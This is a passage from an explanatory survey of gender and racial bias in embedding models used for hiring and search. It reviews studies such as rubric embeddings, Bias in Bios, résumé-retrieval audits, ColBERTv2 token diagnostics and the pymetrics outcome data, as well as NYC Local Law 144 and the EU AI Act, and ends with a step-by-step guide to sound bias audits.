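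DINE uses an autoencoder to turn existing node vectors into interpretable ones. Its loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error. One penalises overlap between the parts of the network that different coordinates explain, and the other keeps any coordinate from being empty. The table compares DeepWalk with and without DINE. The community score uses F1 to measure how well each coordinate's links match the best-fitting community, and the link score is the AUC for predicting hidden links.

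| Network | Community score, DeepWalk | With DINE | Link score, DeepWalk | With DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.433 | 0.641 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| PubMed (citations) | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| Blog (social) | 0.432 | 0.590 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| Flickr (social) | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.759 |
| Wiki (web pages) | 0.445 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.905 |

The coordinates became easier to read in all five networks, and link prediction got clearly worse only in PubMed. *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) introduced a successor, DiSeNE, which learns readable vectors from the start. Each coordinate explains a part of the network, and nodes closer to that part tend to have higher values on that coordinate.

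An auditor of a friendship service could use interpretable embeddings to list the people associated with each coordinate and check whether one gender or ethnic group is heavily over-represented. The leakage test that Chen and colleagues describe cannot do this because it uses the whole vector. However, no published fairness audit appears to have used DINE or DiSeNE yet. DINE's evaluation compared its coordinates with communities found by an algorithm, not with people's gender or ethnicity.

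The closest work in graph fairness is *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (2024), which makes graph neural networks fairer by using vectors that separate different factors. It found that the main source of bias differs between common test networks. Its measures compare the features, vectors and neighbourhoods of whole groups, so they do not locate bias in a single readable coordinate.

Matching coordinates to communities would not always isolate gender either. If a network has 20 communities and each leans moderately towards women or men, the information about gender is spread over 20 coordinates, and deleting one would remove only a small part of it.

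### How a representation passes on biased scores

Many systems learn to score applicants from past human decisions. If those decisions favoured men, the system may learn to do the same, a problem known as label bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines how much of this bias depends on the way the system represents each application.

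The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 cycle. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the true ones. They then added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a random amount with the same average from each woman's, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to represent the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts.

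The audit compared a male and a female version of each application, made by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. It measured the models' bias as the average difference between the predicted scores of the two versions. The replacement names came from past applicants from the same country.

The bias that a model inherits can be derived in three steps. Let r(x) be the representation of application x, Y the true score and B the label bias. An ideal model trained on the altered scores predicts

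E[Y + B | r(x)] = E[Y | r(x)] + E[B | r(x)]

Suppose the label bias depends only on gender and averages β_m for men and β_f for women. If π(x) is the probability, given the representation, that the applicant is a man, then

E[B | r(x)] = β_m π(x) + β_f (1 − π(x)) = β_f + (β_m − β_f) π(x)

Subtracting the prediction for the female version from that for the male version cancels the lone β_f. Averaging over all applications gives

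inherited bias = baseline bias + (β_m − β_f) × average of [ π(male version) − π(female version) ]

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the true scores. The last factor measures how much the representation reveals gender. If this factor is zero, the label bias adds nothing to the difference between the two versions.

In the experiment, β_m − β_f is 2b, and the researchers estimated the last factor at 0.91 and the baseline at −0.64. The formula predicts a bias of 2 × 0.91 − 0.64, or about 1.2 points in favour of men, when b = 1, and 3.9 points when b = 2.5. The measured bias broadly followed these predictions. When the models picked the top 20 per cent of applicants, the share of women fell almost to zero at b = 2.5, and the average true score of those admitted also fell.

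### Another explanation for Amazon's hiring tool

The baseline of −0.64 means that a model trained on the true scores still favoured the female version of an application. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embedding missed some relevant information that correlates with gender, so the model used gender in its place.

Suppose public service adds two points to an applicant's score, and 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men have done it. A model that can detect gender but not public service would add 1.2 points for women and 0.8 for men. Changing a woman's name to a man's on an application would lower its score by 0.4 points, even though the scores the model learned from were not biased.

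Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an internal hiring tool that Amazon scrapped, as Reuters reported in 2018. The tool had penalised résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that it learned from biased hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues argue that missing information could have had the same effect, if the tool's data left out job-relevant features that correlated with gender.

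Less biased hiring records would correct the problem under the first explanation, while the second calls for better information about applicants. Nobody has tested the second explanation on Amazon's data, and the admissions model leaned the opposite way, so it remains only a possibility. Both causes could also have contributed.

### Redaction and orthogonalisation

A simple remedy is to redact signs of gender before computing the embedding, such as by replacing "he" with "they". This makes the male and female versions identical, so the measured bias must be zero. However, a model could still tell men from women in the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent for the originals and 50 per cent for guessing.

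A redacted system can therefore pass a name-swap audit and still discriminate. The average gap between the predictions for actual men and actual women includes the term

(β_m − β_f) × [ average π among men − average π among women ]

This stays positive as long as the redacted text gives any hint of gender.

Another option, marginalisation, scores both versions of each application and averages the results. It also removes the measured bias, but women's advantage in the baseline seems to have been a proxy for real qualifications that the embedding missed, so removing it penalised them unfairly. The class selected this way was weaker and had far fewer women than the one selected with rubric embeddings.

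Orthogonalisation removes gender from the vectors, as linear erasure does. Isley and colleagues object that removing gender completely forces demographic parity, so women's share of those admitted must equal their share of applicants.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 60 places, and 40 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified. Equal shares would give each group 30 places, so at least ten qualified women would lose places to unqualified men. The researchers add that US courts might treat a method that enforces equal shares as illegal gender balancing.

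The objection applies in full only if gender information is removed completely. The researchers' version only made each feature uncorrelated with gender, which does not force exactly equal shares of men and women. In their test, it still had moderate bias and admitted a lower-scoring class than rubric embeddings did. The objection also assumes that the difference in qualifications is real. If the measure of qualification is biased against men or women, equal shares might be closer to the right answer.

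### Rubric embeddings

Isley and colleagues propose keeping only the information experts consider relevant, instead of trying to remove gender from the rest. They worked with admissions officers to define 396 criteria, such as grades in microeconomics, the strength of a recommendation and the clarity of an essay. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. The researchers started with the programme's scoring guide, watched the officers work and revised the list where a preliminary model's results differed from the officers' judgments. The language model GPT-5-mini then recorded the criteria for each applicant.

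| Representation | AUC for recovering gender | Bias between male and female versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 99.6% | Rises with the bias in the scores |
| Embedding of redacted text | 81.3% | Zero by construction |
| Rubric | 61.7% | Close to zero |

At every level of b, the rubric models admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Their classes also ranked well on earlier grades and admissions tests, though not always first. Adding the ordinary embedding to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the true ones, evidently because the extra information helped the model learn the bias.

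The rubric models succeeded partly because the officers who assigned the "true" scores used the guide on which the rubric was based. The researchers partly answered this objection by repeating the test with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses, and the rubric models again chose stronger students than the embedding models did. However, this test covered only people who had been admitted and enrolled.

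The bias was near zero because 335 of the 396 criteria came from transcripts, which contained no names or gendered words, so the researchers left them unchanged in the audit. Only scores on the other 61 criteria could change. Most barely did, but some shifted detectably, so the language model judged the same material slightly differently when the applicant's apparent gender changed. The researchers did not repeat the scoring with another language model.

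A different embedding model, mxbai-embed-large-v1, revealed gender almost as well as OpenAI's, with an AUC of 98.2 per cent. Ordinary embeddings also revealed race, with an AUC of 91.9 per cent. When the researchers added a bias in favour of white applicants, models trained on these embeddings reproduced it, but rubric models did not. When the rubric models used only random subsets of their features, bias stayed near zero, even with a tenth of the features, but the admitted class was weaker.

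#### What a rubric cannot fix

Isley and colleagues concede that a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and that they tested theirs on only one programme. Leaving out group membership can also be a disadvantage, for example in medicine, where membership sometimes helps predict risk, or when an institution wants to correct past exclusion.

A more serious limit is that biased scores can still distort the weight a rubric model gives to a legitimate criterion. If past officers undervalued public service because women did more of it, the model will also give it too little weight. To test this, the researchers added points for applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and took points from everyone else. The rubric models still showed almost no bias between the male and female versions of an application, and they admitted more women than the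 embedding models did. But as the researchers increased the advantage, the applicants chosen by the rubric models had lower true scores, eventually lower than those of applicants chosen with ordinary embeddings. A name-swap audit would miss this problem, but an auditor could find it by checking how much weight the model gives to each field of study.

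## Audits of embedding models in hiring and search

A bias score for a set of vectors doesn't show how an employer's software ranks applicants, so auditors also test the software itself. In the most common test, the name-swap audit, they change only the name or other group cues in a document and record how the software's score for it changes. The method is based on an experiment that two economists ran on human employers.

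### Résumés with randomly assigned names

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) reported how employers responded to 4,870 invented résumés. They sent these résumés between July 2001 and May 2002 in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales and office jobs in Boston and Chicago. Each employer usually received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively white name.

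They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many people did not recognise them as such.

Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with African-American names. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience. Names were assigned to the résumés at random, so the two groups did not differ systematically in anything else, which makes this strong evidence that the names affected callbacks.

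The evidence for a second finding is weaker. Better résumés raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but only 0.5 points for African-American names, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that employers reward white applicants more for their qualifications. The 1.8-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6, so on that comparison alone, it could easily be due to chance.

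The experiment measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. It also covered only people with racially distinctive names and only jobs advertised in newspapers.

Software is easier to audit than employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, but a program can score both versions and will normally give the same scores if the auditor repeats the test. An auditor can run millions of these comparisons in an afternoon. But the comparisons reuse the same names and documents, so a million of them may provide much less evidence than 4,870 separate résumés sent to employers.

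### Guessing occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied the task of working out a person's occupation from an online profile, which recruiters often do by hand. They collected 397,340 biographies from web pages, covering 28 occupations, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They removed each biography's first sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues later tested INLP on these biographies, and the LEACE paper also used them.

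For each occupation, the study measured the equal opportunity gap as the share of women whom the classifier recognised minus the share of men. One classifier recognised 71 per cent of male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of female ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data, so among 1,000 surgeons the classifier would find about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women. A recruiter who contacted everyone it found would have a pool that was only 11.6 per cent women. If a second classifier with the same error rates then screened that pool, women's share would drop to about 9 per cent.

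The researchers compared three ways of representing a biography: a list of the words it contains, the average of its words' vectors, and a neural network that reads the words in order. They also deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text.

| Representation | Predictions that changed when gender words were swapped | Correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation | Same correlation after scrubbing |
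|---|---|---|---|
| List of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average word vector | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The averaged embeddings were the most sensitive to explicit gender words. In all three cases, classifiers tended to miss women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones. Scrubbing narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but this pattern remained.

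The words left in scrubbed biographies still reveal gender. On a set of them with equal numbers of women and men from each occupation, a new classifier identified gender with 68.2 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. It relied on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". Scrubbing only the training data can make the problem worse. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to a network trained on scrubbed ones, it gave "she" more weight than a network trained on the full text did. They attribute this to the word vectors, which let the network respond to a word absent from its training data. An engineer who scrubs the training data therefore has to scrub the applications too.

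The study is better evidence about how gender information remains after scrubbing than about discrimination in hiring. No recruiter used its classifiers, which predicted people's current jobs rather than whether they should be hired.

### Ranking résumés against job descriptions

Newer embedding models can rank applicants without training on past hiring decisions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of them in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*: e5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three are based on the language model Mistral-7B and ranked among the best open models for document search in April 2024.

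The test imitates a search for candidates. The researchers took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and added a name to the top of each résumé. The 120 first names were associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men, and the surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. Each model turned the résumés and job descriptions into vectors, and the résumés with the highest cosine similarity to a job description counted as selected. Résumés from the same occupation as the job description had a similarity 0.0437 higher on average than other résumés, so the ranking was somewhat informative.

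Wilson and Caliskan then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally often among the selected résumés. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1 per cent. Black men fared worst, and in some comparisons the models favoured the other group over them in every test.

These percentages count statistical tests, not people. They do not mean that a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85 per cent of the time. Suppose a model selects 540 résumés with white names and 460 with Black names. The chi-square statistic is

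(540 − 500)² / 500 + (460 − 500)² / 500 = 6.4

which gives a p-value of 0.01 and counts as one case of bias. With 54 and 46 résumés the statistic is 0.64, and the same proportions count as no bias. The share of significant tests thus depends on the number of résumés as well as on the size of the disadvantage.

The choice of names matters even more. In one set, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of web text, to match the relative sizes of the two populations. Wilson and Caliskan found that matching frequencies differently could change which race the models favoured in most tests. Van Loon and colleagues had found a similar problem in WEAT scores from tweets. The two ways of matching answer different questions. Names with realistic frequencies show what applicants would face, while names of equal frequency help to separate the effect of race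 from that of rarity.

Shortening the résumés made the name a larger part of the text and increased the number of biased outcomes by as much as 22.2 per cent. An audit that uses short invented profiles may therefore exaggerate the effect of a name on a full résumé.

The findings also don't carry over to language models that employers ask whether to interview someone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen of these models on pairs of résumés. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points, and only it favoured white applicants. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, while Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gender gap. The study suggests that training meant to align chatbots with human values may have shifted preferences towards women and minorities. These results apply to language models that answer questions, so a company that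 uses embeddings to search résumés would have to test those embeddings separately.

### Nine embedding models on artificial CVs

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, asked whether adversarial training can replace scrubbing. They used FairCVdb, a collection of 24,000 artificial applicants. Each applicant has a short biography, ratings for attributes such as education and experience, an unbiased suitability score and a second score deliberately biased against one gender. They trained their systems on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, and checked the results against the unbiased ones.

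One audit compared nine embedding models, from GloVe and fastText to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. A classifier identified the applicant's gender with 96.9 to 99.5 per cent accuracy from the original biographies and 74.5 to 80.2 per cent from scrubbed ones. Accuracy was highest with OpenAI's large model in both cases. The classifier also used the applicant's ratings as input, so these figures do not measure how much gender information the embedding alone reveals.

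The scoring systems then ranked the applicants. The published recall figures imply that 49 men and 51 women belonged in the true top 100. The table shows how many of them the systems found, averaged over the nine embedding models.

| Biographies and training | Qualified men found | Qualified women found | Places in the top 100 for the less-selected gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 93% | 40% | 22 |
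| Original, adversarial training | 91% | 61% | 35 |
| Scrubbed, ordinary training | 82% | 66% | 43 |
| Scrubbed, adversarial training | 88% | 69% | 43 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal when the biographies still contained names and pronouns, but simply removing those words worked better. Combining the two methods found slightly more qualified people of both genders, but the gap between the genders shrank for only five of the nine embedding models and grew for the other four. Each woman accounts for about two percentage points, so many of the differences between individual models amount to only one or two people.

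Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can supplement scrubbing but not replace it. This fits Elazar and Goldberg's finding that an adversary rarely removes all of the information it targets. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers allowed a larger loss of accuracy when they chose the systems for original biographies. They also did not train a new classifier on the vectors after adversarial training, so it is unknown how much gender information remained. Artificial biographies probably contain fewer indirect signs of gender than real ones, which would make scrubbing look more effective than it is.

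### One biography in thousands of pairs

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six embedding models for matching people with jobs and found a serious error in an initial version of the analysis. Using the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's biography in the same occupation. A higher average was supposed to mean less bias.

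The first version compared two models by treating each pair of biographies as a separate observation. The largest occupation had up to 290 million pairs, and the test gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of only 0.0046.

The pairs are not separate observations. For example, 17,000 men and 17,000 women form 289 million pairs, but there are only 34,000 people, and each person appears in 17,000 of the pairs. One unusual biography shifts all 17,000 together. Suppose the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the pairs were independent, the average for one model would have a standard error of

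0.1 / √289,000,000 = 0.000006

and a difference of 0.0046 between two models would be more than 500 standard errors. The calculation confuses the number of multiplications the computer did with the amount of evidence.

The corrected test compares two models on the same 28 occupations, giving each model one score per occupation. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 28 differences in score by size, ignoring sign, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. If the models were equally biased, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2²⁸, or about 0.000000007, which occurs only if all 28 differences have the same sign.

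Yadav also needed the margin of error for each occupation. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity over all pairs equals the dot product of the two groups' average vectors:

average of (m · f) over all pairs = (average of m) · (average of f)

A program can therefore redraw the sample of people thousands of times and recalculate two averages, without ever building the table of pairs.

The table compares versions of the embedding model E5. Some were trained further to classify pairs of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and others by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.

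| Model | Average similarity of men's and women's biographies | Difference from E5-Base | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | | |
| E5-Base, relevance training | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.218 |
| E5-Base, distillation | 0.599 | −0.177 | 0.000000007 |
| E5-Large, relevance training | 0.719 | −0.057 | 0.00006 |
| E5-Large, distillation | 0.585 | −0.191 | 0.000000007 |

A difference of 0.012 is now well within what chance could produce, though it is more than twice the 0.0046 difference that had looked like overwhelming evidence. The two E5-Large versions are less informative about the training method because the audit had no untrained E5-Large for comparison.

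#### Why re-centring changed the result

The corrected test still has a flaw in what it measures. If a model spreads all biographies further apart, men's and women's biographies become less similar to each other, but so do men's biographies to other men's. The score counts this as more gender bias. An invented case shows the problem:

| | Men's average | Women's average | Score | Score after re-centring |
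|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.88, 0.10) | (0.88, −0.10) | 0.764 | −0.010 |
| Model B | (0.77, 0.05) | (0.77, −0.05) | 0.590 | −0.0025 |

The first coordinate represents what all biographies have in common, and the second represents gender. Model A separates men and women by 0.20 and Model B by 0.10, yet Model A scores higher and so looks less biased. Re-centring subtracts the overall average vector, here (0.88, 0) or (0.77, 0), from each biography's vector. Model B then correctly looks less biased.

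When Yadav re-centred the real vectors or removed the directions in which they vary most, the difference between the distilled models and E5-Base was unstable and sometimes changed sign. Yadav still reports in the abstract that distillation significantly increased bias, without mentioning this check. Even very small p-values are evidence only that the score changed, not that it changed because of gender.

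A better score would compare the similarity between the groups with the similarity within them:

(m̄ · m̄ + f̄ · f̄) / 2 − m̄ · f̄ = |m̄ − f̄|² / 2

Here m̄ and f̄ are the men's and women's average vectors. Re-centring cannot affect this quantity, because subtracting the same vector from both averages does not change their difference. The quantity is 0.020 for Model A and 0.005 for Model B. An auditor would still have to divide it by the overall spread of the vectors before comparing models that differ in anisotropy.

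Yadav relies instead on agreement with a second test, StereoSet, which checks whether a sentence lies closer to a stereotyped continuation than to an anti-stereotyped one. On stereotypes about professions, both distilled models leaned significantly towards the stereotype (by 0.0129 and 0.0066), while E5-Base did not (0.0018). But Yadav tested each score only against zero and did not compare the distilled models with E5-Base directly. On race the order reversed, with 0.0094 for E5-Base and −0.0004 for its distilled version. The case against distillation is therefore weak, though the lesson about counting pairs is sound.

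### Which part of a search score changes with the name

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, looked inside the score of a search model called ColBERTv2. Most embedding models compress a whole document into one vector. ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for each token in the query and the document, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the matches:

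S(Q, D) = Σ c_i, where c_i = the highest value of q_i · d_j over all document tokens j

Because the score is a sum, the effect of a name swap is a sum too. If D_A and D_B differ only in the name, then

S(Q, D_A) − S(Q, D_B) = Σ [ c_i(D_A) − c_i(D_B) ]

and each term is the change at one query token. In one test the query was "Who is an experienced doctor?" and the document described someone with more than ten years of experience. The version with the name Neha scored 2.474, and the one with Jasmine scored 2.724. The match for "doctor" was slightly better for Neha, by 0.011, while the match for "who" was worse by 0.030. A single total would hide the fact that the two changes went in opposite directions.

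The audit combined 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 short profiles, for a total of 55,440 swaps. On average, the match changed 1.44 times as much for the grammatical tokens ("who", "is", "an" and the question mark) as for the content words ("experienced" and the profession). The ratio falls to 1.14 when the grammatical tokens are compared with the profession words alone, because the match for "experienced" hardly changed with the names. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the document as being about a different kind of person.

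Kong then made other edits to see whether they produced the same pattern. The last column gives the average change as a share of the document's score.

| Edit | Ratio of grammatical to content tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| One person's name for another | 1.39 | 11.4% |
| "Emily" for an invented string, such as "Zephyrox" | 1.59 | 13.7% |
| "Ten" for another number | 1.61 | 1.5% |
| One adjective for another | 1.17 | 3.4% |
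| Harvard for Stanford, and similar | 0.92 | 4.7% |

Invented strings and numbers produced at least as high a ratio as names, so the ratio cannot serve as a sign of racial or gender bias. Names changed the total score far more than numbers, adjectives or universities did, but a meaningless string changed it even more, which suggests that unfamiliar spelling accounts for some of the effect. Each kind of edit used only five word pairs, too few to establish which ratios really differ.

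Another test used 59 of the audit's 60 names to try to predict how the remaining name affects the grammatical tokens. The race and gender associated with a name explained 11 per cent of the variation, its letter sequences explained 13 per cent, and both together explained 19 per cent. Names from the same group tend to share spellings, so the test cannot separate the two causes. Either cause would lower an applicant's rank by the same amount, but better handling of rare spellings would fix only the effect of spelling.

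An earlier draft had concluded the opposite, that the pattern was connected with identity. Its program left out a step that compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 128. The program also replaced "ten" inside longer words, which corrupted the number test. With the vectors uncompressed, the ratio was 1.81 for names, 1.05 for adjectives and 0.71 for institutions. When Kong corrected the program, the main result changed only from 1.43 to 1.44, so repeating the main test alone would not have exposed the mistake.

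Even the corrected program differs from the official ColBERTv2 software in several ways, and the profiles are short and mostly artificial. The audit also measures scores, not ranks. An 11 per cent change in score may move a candidate from first place to fiftieth or have no effect on rank, depending on how close the competing documents' scores are.

### Real outcomes, position by position

Records of real decisions can reveal problems that no test of names would find. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. The study shows how to audit outcomes, but it provides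 no evidence about how embeddings behave because the system did not use text embeddings.

American regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide when a selection procedure deserves scrutiny. It compares selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A ratio counts as adverse impact if it is below 0.8 and statistically significant, so the system passes, as the company's own researchers had reported.

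However, US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Among the 772 positions with at least 30 applicants who identified as Black, 17.6 per cent had adverse impact on Black applicants, or 10.6 per cent after correcting for the number of tests. About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants went to such positions, and about 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants.

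Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how pooling hides this. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two can cancel out. Pooled figures can mislead even when every position disadvantages the same group, as in this invented case:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
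|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 210 of 300 (70%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 0.78 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 1.14 |

Both positions fail the rule, but the total seems to favour Black applicants because most of them applied for the job where most applicants are recommended. In the pymetrics data, only 0.5 per cent of positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so strong reversals between jobs were rare. More often, the many positions with small gaps must have outweighed the minority with large ones.

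These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model that is fair in testing may not be fair after release, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those in the test group. Only 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, which adds some uncertainty to all the rates. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026).

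The records also included applications by the same people to different employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none. If rejections were independent, each with the average probability of 41.8 per cent, only about 0.02 per cent would be rejected all ten times. This calculation ignores differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. A few popular embedding models could have a similar effect if many employers used them to rank résumés, and an audit of one employer would not detect it.

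### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

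The law covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation, so it applies to résumé rankings that use embeddings. It does not require a test of the vectors themselves or set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. Its rules also allow auditors to combine data from several employers in some circumstances, which could hide disparities as the pymetrics totals did.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruitment and selection as high-risk. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* lists the resulting duties as documented risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Providers of hiring systems must examine the data for possible bias, but they generally don't need an outside auditor because the Act lets them assess their own compliance. The Act as adopted in 2024 said these duties would start in August 2026. In November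 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check the amended text for the start date.

The Act is more likely than the New York law to lead to scrutiny of the embedding, because a provider can hardly document the risks of a ranking without examining the model that produces it. But the main duties fall on the provider of the hiring system. A company that supplies only a general-purpose embedding model must give that provider the information it needs, and no rule requires a bias test of the vectors, such as WEAT.

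Human oversight may also be a weaker safeguard than the Act assumes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated AI that preferred some races. They followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. Few laws require audits, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) noted in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

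### The order of a sound audit

An auditor can avoid the errors in these studies by taking the following steps in order. A mistake in an early step invalidates everything after it.

1. Name the decision and the harm, such as a qualified woman who misses the shortlist. The audits of E5 and ColBERTv2 measured similarities and scores, so neither can show whether anyone would lose a place.

2. Run the system exactly as the employer does, and check the program on cases with known answers. Two programming errors together reversed the conclusion of the ColBERTv2 draft.

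3. Choose names and documents before looking at any results. The auditor should use full-length résumés and report results for names of equal frequency as well as for names as rare as they are in life, since this choice could change which race the résumé rankings favoured.

4. Add control edits, such as invented strings and changed numbers. Without them, the reaction to "who" and "is" would have passed for a reaction to identity.

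5. Decide what counts as one observation, and calculate p-values from people, names or occupations. The E5 audit first counted pairs and found overwhelming evidence for a negligible difference.

6. Compare similarity between groups with similarity within them, and repeat the measurement after re-centring. The apparent effect of distillation did not survive this check.

7. If the system scrubs names and pronouns, compare the results of real women and men, and train a new classifier to look for gender in the vectors. A name swap finds nothing once the names are gone, although classifiers could still identify gender in about three-quarters of the scrubbed FairCVdb biographies.

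8. After release, calculate selection rates for each position and correct for the number of tests. Where possible, follow applicants across employers. The pymetrics system passed on its totals while more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed.
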